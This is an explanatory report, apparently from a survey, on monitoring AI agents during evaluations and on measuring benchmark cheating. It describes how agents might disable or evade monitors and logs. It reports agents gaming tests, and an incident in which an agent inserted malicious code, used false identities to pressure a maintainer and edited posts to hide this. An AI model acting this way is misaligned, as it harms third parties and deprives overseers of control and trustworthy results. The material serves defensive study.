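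Agents read much of their information through tools, and this seems to make the omission worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people have different preferences, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers measured how often the answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

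unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the influence goes unrecorded in 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). For every model, this figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the same text arrived through a tool. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

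The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read transcripts from eight of the models and judge how much each answer had been tailored to the user. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, which is better than chance but still means it ranked many cases in the wrong order. When the preference was in the user's message, seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.02. When the preference came through a tool, seeing the reasoning made no detectable difference.

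The set-up was artificial because the researchers wrote the tool call and the models only continued from its output. Agreeing with a user's politics is also very different from sabotage. But agents routinely read emails, web pages and files through tools, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about monitors that rely on written reasoning.

Training can produce the same omission. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time. As ordinary training continued, it followed wrong hints much more often, but the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned the hints stayed low and unstable.

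### When the monitor fails with the system

Monitoring can also fail without any AI or tampering. On 28 February 2017, an employee of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, which took down the storage service S3 in one of Amazon's largest regions. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the console for updating the public status dashboard depended on S3, so staff could not change the status of individual services from the start of the failure at 9:37 a.m. until 11:37 a.m.

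During the AWS outage, the dashboard kept showing that everything was operating normally, according to eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash*. It was displaying the last status it had received, which customers could easily mistake for the current one. Amazon had to use Twitter and a banner on the dashboard to tell customers about the problem, and it later changed the console to run across several regions.

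In an agent evaluation, a runaway program can fill the disk that holds both the agent's work and the monitor's records. If the monitor can't save new entries, the last one may describe a healthy run, and someone who checks only the latest status would see nothing wrong.

A monitor can also keep running but give misleading results. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) summarises a 2017 paper by Peng Huang and colleagues on gray failures, which are partial faults in cloud systems such as slow performance, random loss of network traffic and memory leaks. Many safeguards assume that a component either works or stops completely. A component with a gray failure does neither, so it may pass its health checks while its users have serious problems.

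*Gray Failures* (2020), another review of the paper, gives the example of a service whose health checks run inside the data centre. The checks succeed because the service is working, but users outside have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall. In the abstract of a later talk, Huang identified the key feature of such faults as "differential observability", meaning that different observers see the same system in different states.

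A log collector in an agent's container could pass every health check while losing a large share of the records it sends out. The health check tests only whether the collector is running, so to detect the loss, the evaluator would have to compare the records that arrived with other evidence of what the agent did.

### Why silence is ambiguous

When no alert arrives, the person waiting for one cannot tell whether the agent did nothing wrong, the recorder missed an action, the storage lost the record, the reader misjudged it, or the alert was sent but not delivered.

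How reassuring silence should be depends on how often a real problem would have produced an alert. Let p be the share of runs with a serious problem and d the chance that such a problem leads to an alert. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a silent run contains a problem is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The table assumes that 2% of runs contain a serious problem.

| Chance that a problem leads to an alert | Chance that a silent run contains a problem |
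|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02% |
| 81% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

With the 81% from the upload example, silence from the monitor cuts the risk from 2% to about 0.4%. If the monitor has stopped working, silence provides no information and the risk stays at 2%.

An evaluator who estimates d from how often the monitor is running can be badly wrong when the monitor shares an environment with the agent. Suppose 2% of runs have a serious problem, and the monitor is running in 99% of all runs and detects every problem when it is. If its failures are spread at random, it catches 99% of problems. But the agent's misbehaviour might disable the monitor, or one fault might cause both the problem and the failure. If every failure falls in a run with a serious problem, the monitor misses half of the problems, even though it is still running in 99% of runs.

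## Recording and monitoring from outside

An agent is less likely to disable a monitor that runs outside its environment, but running it elsewhere does not make it reliable. James Anderson set out criteria for this kind of component in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against a list of what the program may do. He required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

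A reference monitor blocks forbidden actions, whereas many monitors of AI agents only record them or raise an alarm. The requirements are still useful for both. Houlamy and colleagues cite a position paper in which Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the system around an agent should meet the first two requirements and treat the model as untrusted.

### Anderson's requirements applied to an agent

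**Tamper resistance** has to cover everything the monitor depends on, including its settings, its stored records and the route its alerts take. A firewall on another machine offers little protection if the agent has a cloud password that lets it change the firewall's rules. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to limit agents' permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly.

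Checking every action is difficult when the agent has a command line. A monitor may approve one command that starts a script, and the script may open hundreds of files. A monitor in the operating system can observe each file access, but it cannot follow effects elsewhere. If an agent emails someone and persuades them to run a program, the monitor can at best record the email.

The most popular kind of monitor fails Anderson's requirement of **being small enough to verify**. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring. Nobody can analyse a large language model as completely as Anderson required, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A list of permitted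 network addresses is easier to verify because it may fit on one page.

But a short list of rules can't detect when a friendly message to a stranger is an attempt at fraud. It therefore makes sense to use both a small mechanism to enforce fixed limits and a language model to look for problems that no simple rule describes. The limits then still hold if the agent's writing misleads the model.

### Five places to observe from

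In a variation on the earlier example, an agent uploads a confidential file to an outside website using a program it has written. How much an observer learns about the upload depends on where the observer is located.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-request relay | The prompts sent to the model and the replies, including requested tool calls | What programs do without reporting back | The agent's software to report tool results truthfully |
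| Network proxy | Destinations, times and amounts of data, plus contents if it can decrypt them | Anything that stays inside the sandbox | The network set-up to leave no other way out |
| Host operating system | Programs starting, files opening and connections in each container | The purpose of these events, and most activity inside a virtual machine | The kernel that the agent's programs also use |
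| Hypervisor | The memory, disk and devices of a virtual machine | The meaning of the raw data, unless it knows the guest system's layout | The hypervisor and its model of the guest |
| Separate machine | Whatever other observers send it, or traffic that passes through it | Everything else | The source of its data |

The relay sits between the agent's software and the model. In the upload example, it would record the model writing the program and asking to run it. It would not record the upload itself unless the program printed something about it. The agent could also avoid the relay by connecting to a different model, unless another control blocks that connection.

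A network proxy could record the upload itself. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy would show where the data went and how much was sent, but not that it was confidential. To read the contents, the evaluator has to install the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy as the other end of the connection. The proxy can then also read any passwords sent through it.

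Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a recorder on the host can log the upload program opening the file and then connecting to the website. But a flaw in the shared kernel could let the agent escape its container and take over the recorder. Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can already exploit a misconfigured container.

A hypervisor is software that runs a virtual machine from outside. Firecracker, a hypervisor for microVMs, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. Its smaller size brings it closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement, but it still relies on part of the host's Linux kernel.

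A separate machine provides the most independence from the agent but the least detail about what the agent does. It is a good place to store records and run alarms, because it keeps working if the agent's host crashes or the agent takes control of that host.

### Looking into a virtual machine

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed monitoring from the hypervisor in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). Intrusion detectors at the time ran either on the monitored computer, where they had a good view but were easy to attack, or on the network, where they were harder to attack but had a poor view. A detector in the hypervisor could combine a good view with strong isolation.

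The Livewire prototype could read the virtual machine's memory and processor state and block certain operations, such as changes to protected memory. But the hypervisor handles memory as numbered locations, without labels showing which ones hold a file or a running program. Livewire therefore used a library with information about the exact version of Linux inside the machine. To list the running programs, the library found where that version stores the first entry, then followed the links from each entry to the next.

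One of Livewire's checks, called a "lie detector", got a list of running programs from the virtual machine in the normal way and compared it with the list Livewire had built from the machine's memory. If a program appeared only in the second list, something inside the machine was probably hiding it. An evaluator could use the same method on an agent's sandbox by comparing the processes that the agent's own tools report with those visible from outside.

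The method depends on the library having an accurate description of the guest system's memory layout. An ordinary software update can change that layout, and an attacker who controls the guest's kernel might change it on purpose so that the library reads the wrong data. An outside monitor that checks memory only at intervals can also miss brief events.

### From raw events to intentions

Researchers call the distance between raw data and its meaning the semantic gap. Livewire's library narrowed it by turning memory into lists of programs and files. AI agents add a further gap between these programs and files and what the agent was trying to do.

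An event log might show that a program opened a customer list and sent four megabytes to an outside address. That could be theft or a backup that the user requested, and the log could be identical in both cases because the difference lies in the user's instructions. Volume is also a problem, because installing one package can open thousands of files. A relay has the instructions and the agent's stated reasons, but no independent evidence of what happened.

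*AgentSight* (2025), by Yusheng Zheng, Yanpeng Hu and colleagues, tries to join the two kinds of record. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, and works in four steps:

1. It attaches to the encryption functions that the agent's software calls, so it can read the model's prompts and replies in plain text.
2. It records system events, such as programs starting, files opening and network connections.
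3. It links the two by checking which process started which, how close together events occurred, and whether text from a model's reply reappears in a command.
4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which looks for problems.

In the upload example, AgentSight could link the model's request to run the program to the file access and network connection that followed. Its developers report that it slows the agent by less than 3% and that it detected an attack in which hidden instructions misled an agent. It needs no changes to the agent's software, so it can observe commercial agents whose code is not public.

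AgentSight is more convincing as a tool for understanding an agent than as protection against one that tries to avoid it or takes over the host. A program with its own encryption code would not call the functions that AgentSight watches, although the kernel would still record the connection. Its links rely partly on timing and may be wrong when several sub-agents work at once. The recorder also shares a kernel with the agent, and the final step depends on a language model that reads text the agent wrote.

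### Tamper-evident logs

Someone may gain control of a recorder wherever it runs, but cryptography can protect the records it made before then. Bellare and Yee set out this idea in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), and Schneier and Kelsey developed a fuller system in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).

Before recording starts, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, K₁. For each record i, the recorder then does three things:

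1. It uses the current key to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without that key: tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, recordᵢ).
2. It derives the next key with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate forwards but not feasible to reverse: Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).
3. It erases the old key, Kᵢ.

To check the log, the trusted machine starts from K₁, computes every later key, and recalculates every tag. Bellare and Yee change the key once per time period instead of once per record. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt the records and link each one to all earlier ones.

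Suppose an agent takes over the recorder just after the recorder saves record 1,000, when the only key on the machine is K₁₀₀₁. If the agent edits record 640, it can't produce a matching tag, because that requires K₆₄₀, which it can't compute from K₁₀₀₁. Removing record 640 also fails, because record 641 would move into its place and have the wrong tag. A record of the takeover may also survive if the recorder saved it before losing control.

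The agent can, however, write anything from record 1,001 onwards, with valid tags. It can also delete records 901 to 1,000 and switch the recorder off. The remaining 900 records would all pass the check, and the recorder would appear to have stopped earlier. The tags also don't stop anyone from destroying the whole log, since they only make altered records detectable.

For this reason, the recorder must send copies soon after making them to external storage that allows new records but not edits or deletions. If it sends a batch every ten seconds, an agent that takes over can destroy only about the last ten seconds of earlier records. Those seconds may include the takeover, so shorter intervals are better. The tags are still useful for checking that nobody altered the copies later.

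The scheme also fails if an old key survives. Evaluators often save snapshots of virtual machines, and a snapshot of the recorder contains the key in use at that moment. And a valid tag does not show that a record was true when the recorder wrote it. If the agent's software supplied a false tool result, the log will contain that false result with a valid tag.

### Testing the monitor

Evaluators have to test a monitor as they would any safety equipment.

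**Planted events** are harmless imitations of the problems a monitor should catch. Evaluators might send a fake confidential file to their own server. Planted events are most useful when they test the whole route from the recorder to a person who confirms receiving the alert. If 60 independent planted events all produce alerts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 5% on the miss rate.

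That limit applies only to events like the planted ones. A monitor that catches an obvious upload may miss one that an agent has split into small pieces and disguised as software updates. Finding such gaps requires people or models that try to get past the monitor. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies this way.

Outsiders may also need to check whether a company's monitors are running everywhere they should be. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, including that monitors cover all internal uses of AI agents, would detect a rogue agent, and are themselves trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Planted events alone could not establish that monitors cover all internal uses, because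 testers can plant events only in systems they know about.

**Heartbeats** are regular messages that show a recorder is still working. A separate machine raises an alarm when they stop. Suppose a recorder sends one every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and 1% are lost at random. An alarm after every missed heartbeat would go off about 29 times a day, and staff would soon ignore it. If the machine waits for three misses in a row, false alarms fall to about one a year (2,880 × 0.01³ × 365), and it still detects a failed recorder within about 90 seconds.

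The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a network fault usually causes several in a row. A heartbeat can also keep arriving from a recorder that is losing most of its records. Planted events in the same stream can reveal this loss, and so can **alarms for missing data**. If records are numbered consecutively, a jump from 412 to 430 means 17 are missing. An evaluator can also compare logs from different recording positions, for example by checking that every command in the relay's log has a matching process in the host's log.

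A status page can do a similar check by showing the age of its latest data and changing colour when that data is too old. With this check, AWS's dashboard would have shown that its data was out of date during the 2017 outage.

Someone must also be able to act on an alarm. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

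### When monitors fail together

Using two monitors seems an easy way to catch more problems. If each misses 10% of them and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The benefit mostly disappears if something can disable both at once. Let m be the miss rate of each monitor when both are working, and c the chance that a shared fault disables both during a problem. The chance that both miss it is then:

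c + (1 − c)m²

With m = 10% and c = 5%, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%. That is about six times the 1% of problems the pair would miss without the shared fault.

In this example, each monitor alone misses 14.5% of problems, because the shared fault adds to its ordinary misses. If an evaluator had instead measured a 10% miss rate that already included the shared fault, the joint miss rate would be about 5.3%, still more than five times the rate for independent monitors.

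Adding a third monitor with the same weakness lowers the 6% miss rate only to about 5.1%. Halving the chance of the shared fault, without adding a monitor, lowers it to about 3.5%. Once shared faults account for most of the misses, evaluators gain more by making the monitors different than by adding more.

Programs developed independently can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. In a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers made mistakes on them.

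According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, companies often build their AI monitors from their own internal models, so an argument that persuades the agent that an action is acceptable might persuade its monitor too. Two language models that read the same transcript will also both miss anything the transcript leaves out. A transcript reader and a network rule are less likely to fail in the same way, but neither helps if their alerts go only to one person and that person is asleep.

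### AISI's testing incident

An incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much an observer's position can matter. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It tested seven models in 122 runs, each inside a virtual machine, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

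In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

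AISI discovered this through general network monitoring outside the test machine. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving the machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert did not show what the agent was doing, so the evaluation team read the detailed record of the agent's activity and quickly found the malicious code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

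The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, however, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. The alarm also depended on the agent using Tor, which is unusual enough to attract attention. If the agent had contacted GitHub only through its normal website, its network traffic would probably have looked much like a programmer's.

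Experts disagree about what the incident reveals about the models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of agents going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Hobbhahn is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators have not authorised. AISI's evidence partly supports both views. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

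AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

- **Tighter internet controls.** AISI's cyber ranges had been an exception to the fine-grained network controls it already used elsewhere. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
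- **Real-time monitoring.** AISI set out to build monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Redesigned evaluations.** AISI reassessed its tasks and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Its plans included checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

AISI describes this as the first phase of the work, after which it could resume most of its evaluations. The network limits reduce what an agent can do even if no monitor notices, while real-time monitoring could shorten the three days to minutes. Checking that tasks are solvable removes one source of pressure to go out of bounds, though it was not the only one in this incident.

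### Delay, privacy and realism

These protections delay testing. AISI's riskiest tests stopped for about two months while new models were appearing every few weeks. Real-time blocking also slows each run. If a monitor takes two seconds to approve each action, a run with 500 actions takes about 17 minutes longer.

False alarms can be a bigger burden than the checks. Suppose the monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, independently each time. A run with 500 harmless actions then has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). An evaluator could let the agent continue while a person reviews the alarm, but some harmful actions, such as sending a file, take only a moment and can't be undone. It may be best to block only those and review the rest afterwards.

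The monitoring positions that reveal the most about an agent also reveal the most about the people whose data it handles. This matters little in a test with invented data, but companies also monitor agents that work on their employees' real files and messages. In those cases, a relay or decrypting proxy collects private conversations and passwords, and its archive becomes a target for theft. Recording only destinations and amounts of data is less intrusive, but it widens the semantic gap. A company can also keep full contents for a short time and let staff open them only after an alert.

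An agent in a sandbox can uncover information that its evaluators want to keep private. In April 2026, AISI reported placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Records and monitoring tools within an agent's reach can reveal more of this information, which is another reason to keep them outside the sandbox.

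Loss of realism is the hardest drawback to avoid, because a model without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. Controls can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. For example, a proxy's certificate is visible inside the sandbox, but it is not strong evidence of a test because many ordinary companies inspect their traffic the same way.

An evaluator can study the most dangerous behaviour in a simulation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A simulation puts no real maintainer at risk, but the model may recognise it as a test.

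## How often results are misleading

Published cheating rates for the same model can differ widely. On *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted work that bypassed the tests in 0.5% of its runs. The Decoder reports that the model attempted to cheat in 9.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that it had cheated on 24% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in their comparison.

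All three figures could be right, because they count different events. Even within one set of runs, the cheating rate depends on which event is counted. Of the 1,300 runs on SWE-Marathon, 13.8% included at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the test, 10.2% submitted a clear bypass, and none received credit for a bypass.

The cheating rate also depends on which tasks are counted. Luo and colleagues reviewed only passing runs, because they wanted to know how many passes were genuine. They found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 39 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which is 56% of the 70 it attempted and 75% of the 52 it passed. Their headline figure is 73% because it covers only the 49 tasks that Opus 4.7 also passed.

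Reward hacking is more common on tasks that offer more opportunity for it. In 2025, METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring code on RE-Bench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms and that researchers should not pool them into one rate.

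### Measurements by what they count

The table sorts the main measurements into exposure, use and effect. It includes *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by going against the instructions, and METR (2026), which estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored cheating.

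| What it counts | Source | Result | Denominator | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | Wang and colleagues | Near-perfect scores without solving tasks on 9 | 10 benchmarks | Popular benchmarks, attacked by a tool built to find exploits |
| Exposed tasks | Audit cited by Luo and colleagues | 16% | 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks | Attackers who had only the task description |
| Successful cheating | Hamin and Edelman | 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and type | CAISI's logs for each benchmark | Old logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes |
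| Attempted cheating | The Decoder, on AISI's tests | 7.8% to 14.1%, by model | Each model's runs (475 for GPT-5.4) | Cybersecurity tests with no prompt to cheat |
| Submitted bypasses | *SWE-Marathon* | 10.2%, none rewarded | 1,300 runs | All runs in the main experiment |
| Passed tasks with cheating | Luo and colleagues | 0% to 73%, by model | 36 to 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks per model | Tasks that the compared models had passed |
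| Runs with reward hacking | Zheng and colleagues | 69% | 456 runs | Chosen from over 31,000, including some where someone had prompted the exploit |
| Passes on impossible tasks | Zhong and colleagues | 76% for GPT-5 | 349 tasks | Tasks altered to rule out an honest pass |
| Wrong verdicts | Houlamy and colleagues | 5 crashes counted as passes | 1,374 comparisons | Agents trying to solve the tasks |
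| Change in score | Jain | 14.1 points lower for Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | The same model with known leaks sealed |
| Change in score | METR | 11.3 hours to over 270 | One model's runs on METR's software tasks | The same runs under different scoring rules |

These rows use different tasks, models and definitions, so an evaluator can't combine them, for example by multiplying the 16% of exposed tasks by a rate of use.

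### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI's figures come closest to a rate for ordinary testing, because the logs came from evaluations that were not about cheating. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript, along with the original score and the intended solution. Their rubric listed known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a general category for anything else. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

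| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating found | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Finding answers or walkthroughs online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Reading a newer version of the code: o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passing the tests without a real fix: o4-mini five times | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | 15 | Causing the required effect without the intended vulnerability: Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

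The SWE-bench Verified logs contain one run per task from each of five models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. The number of runs per model varies in the other two benchmarks. The Cybench logs also include older Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

The much higher rate on CVE-Bench is probably due more to its tasks than to the models. An agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability, but the grader checks only for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive, so a model could pass by overloading the server. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, and with only 15 tasks, a few flawed ones can raise the rate considerably.

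Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in the Cybench logs tried to guess an answer at least once, and no guess worked. Some of the successful cheating broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the Cybench prompt had no instruction against looking up answers.

The human check removed false alarms but could not recover cases that the reviewing models had missed, so CAISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The rates are also out of date, because the tested models are from 2025 or earlier and CAISI has since decided to run coding evaluations offline and limit internet access in cybersecurity evaluations.

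### Figures from 2026

METR's 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. Besides the o3 rates, METR saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit test cases in a preliminary evaluation and found that GPT-5 reward hacked in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%).

In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

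The first rule assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and the second assumes that it could. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Language-model judges labelled a pass "unearned" if the solution did not show the intended ability. They called it a violation only if they also found evidence of a specific cheating method, intent, and a link to the grade. The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro.

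| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 Codex almost never cheated deliberately by this standard, but 30% of its passes were still unearned. The last column is more useful to someone who relies on the score, because an unearned pass makes the score a less accurate measure of the model's ability, whether or not the model meant to cheat.

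The rates rose sharply and then fell, but this may not reflect a change in the models' honesty. Most of the fall was in copying from the project's history, and Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to that history or to the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to copy. They also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the fall, since Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

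Fable 5's violation rate varied widely between benchmarks. It was 73% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the model had no violations on 295 tasks from MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, and one on 67 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Leaks in SWE-Bench Pro probably explain much of the high rate there.

The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. Those were the clearer cases, so the check provides little evidence of the judges' accuracy on runs where people disagree.

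One encouraging result from SWE-Marathon is that its defences rejected all 132 bypasses its audit identified. But the audit finds cheating through traces in the transcript or alarms in the grader, so an exploit that avoided both would have passed without being counted. SWE-Marathon acknowledges that it has not measured how many cases the audit misses.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

ImpossibleBench avoids much of this uncertainty because the correct result is known in advance. Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is instructed to follow the written specification and to stop if it finds a faulty test, so every pass is a false pass.

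ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. ImpossibleBench checked the 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by running the official fix and an empty submission, and removed any altered task that either could pass. It could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they have no standard solutions.

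GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to the same question.

CAISI's review found no case of GPT-5 passing the tests in the ordinary version of SWE-bench Verified without a real fix. Some of the gap between this result and ImpossibleBench's may come from cases the review missed, but the main difference is that an agent can pass an ordinary task by doing the work. ImpossibleBench measures how a model behaves when honest work cannot succeed and the model has access to the tests. Its results are useful for comparing models and safeguards, but they do not estimate how many passes on ordinary tasks are false.

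Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Letting the model stop and ask for human help lowered the SWE-bench rate further, to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also hurt performance on the original tasks.

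*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on machine-learning tasks with deliberately planted, optional ways to cheat. In 552 matched pairs of runs, agents took the shortcut in 61% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 56% with a prompt that addressed validity. The second prompt made agents more likely to admit that the shortcut was invalid, but most that took it with the ordinary prompt also took it with the second.

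### Why 69% is not a general rate

Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs (69%) in their BenchShield corpus. Three people independently reviewed every run, so the labels are probably better than those in most of these studies, but the way the runs were collected is a problem.

The researchers drew the 456 runs in the corpus from more than 31,000 public runs. Nearly all of the 31,000 came from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, but these supplied only 73 of the 456. The other 383 came from public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. The corpus includes runs where someone had prompted the agent to cheat, as well as runs where it cheated without being prompted to. It also counts failed attempts, so 69% is not the share of results that were wrong, even within the corpus.

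The percentage of runs in the corpus that involved reward hacking is a poor estimate of the rate across all the original runs. For example, the corpus contains 55 of SkillsBench's 23,648 runs, and 48 of those 55 (87%) involved reward hacking. If none of the other runs did, the rate across all runs would be 0.2%. It could also be far higher, but the corpus has no random sample of the other runs from which to estimate it.

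Zheng and colleagues say the 69% confirms the scale of the problem, but that claim is stronger than a sample selected this way can support. The corpus is much better evidence of how agents cheat and when in a run they do it.

### Correcting an audit for its own errors

Even with a random sample, the share of runs that an audit flags is not the share that involved cheating. The audit's sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest runs that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of cheating runs, then:

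flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an audit flags 6% of runs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the estimated share of runs with cheating is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. In 1,000 runs, about 51 would involve cheating, and the audit would flag 41 of them. It would also flag 19 of the 949 honest runs, for a total of 60.

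The estimate depends heavily on sensitivity, which evaluators often don't know. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 6% and the specificity at 98%.

| Sensitivity | Estimated share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 5.1% |
| 65% | 6.3% |
| 42% | 10% |
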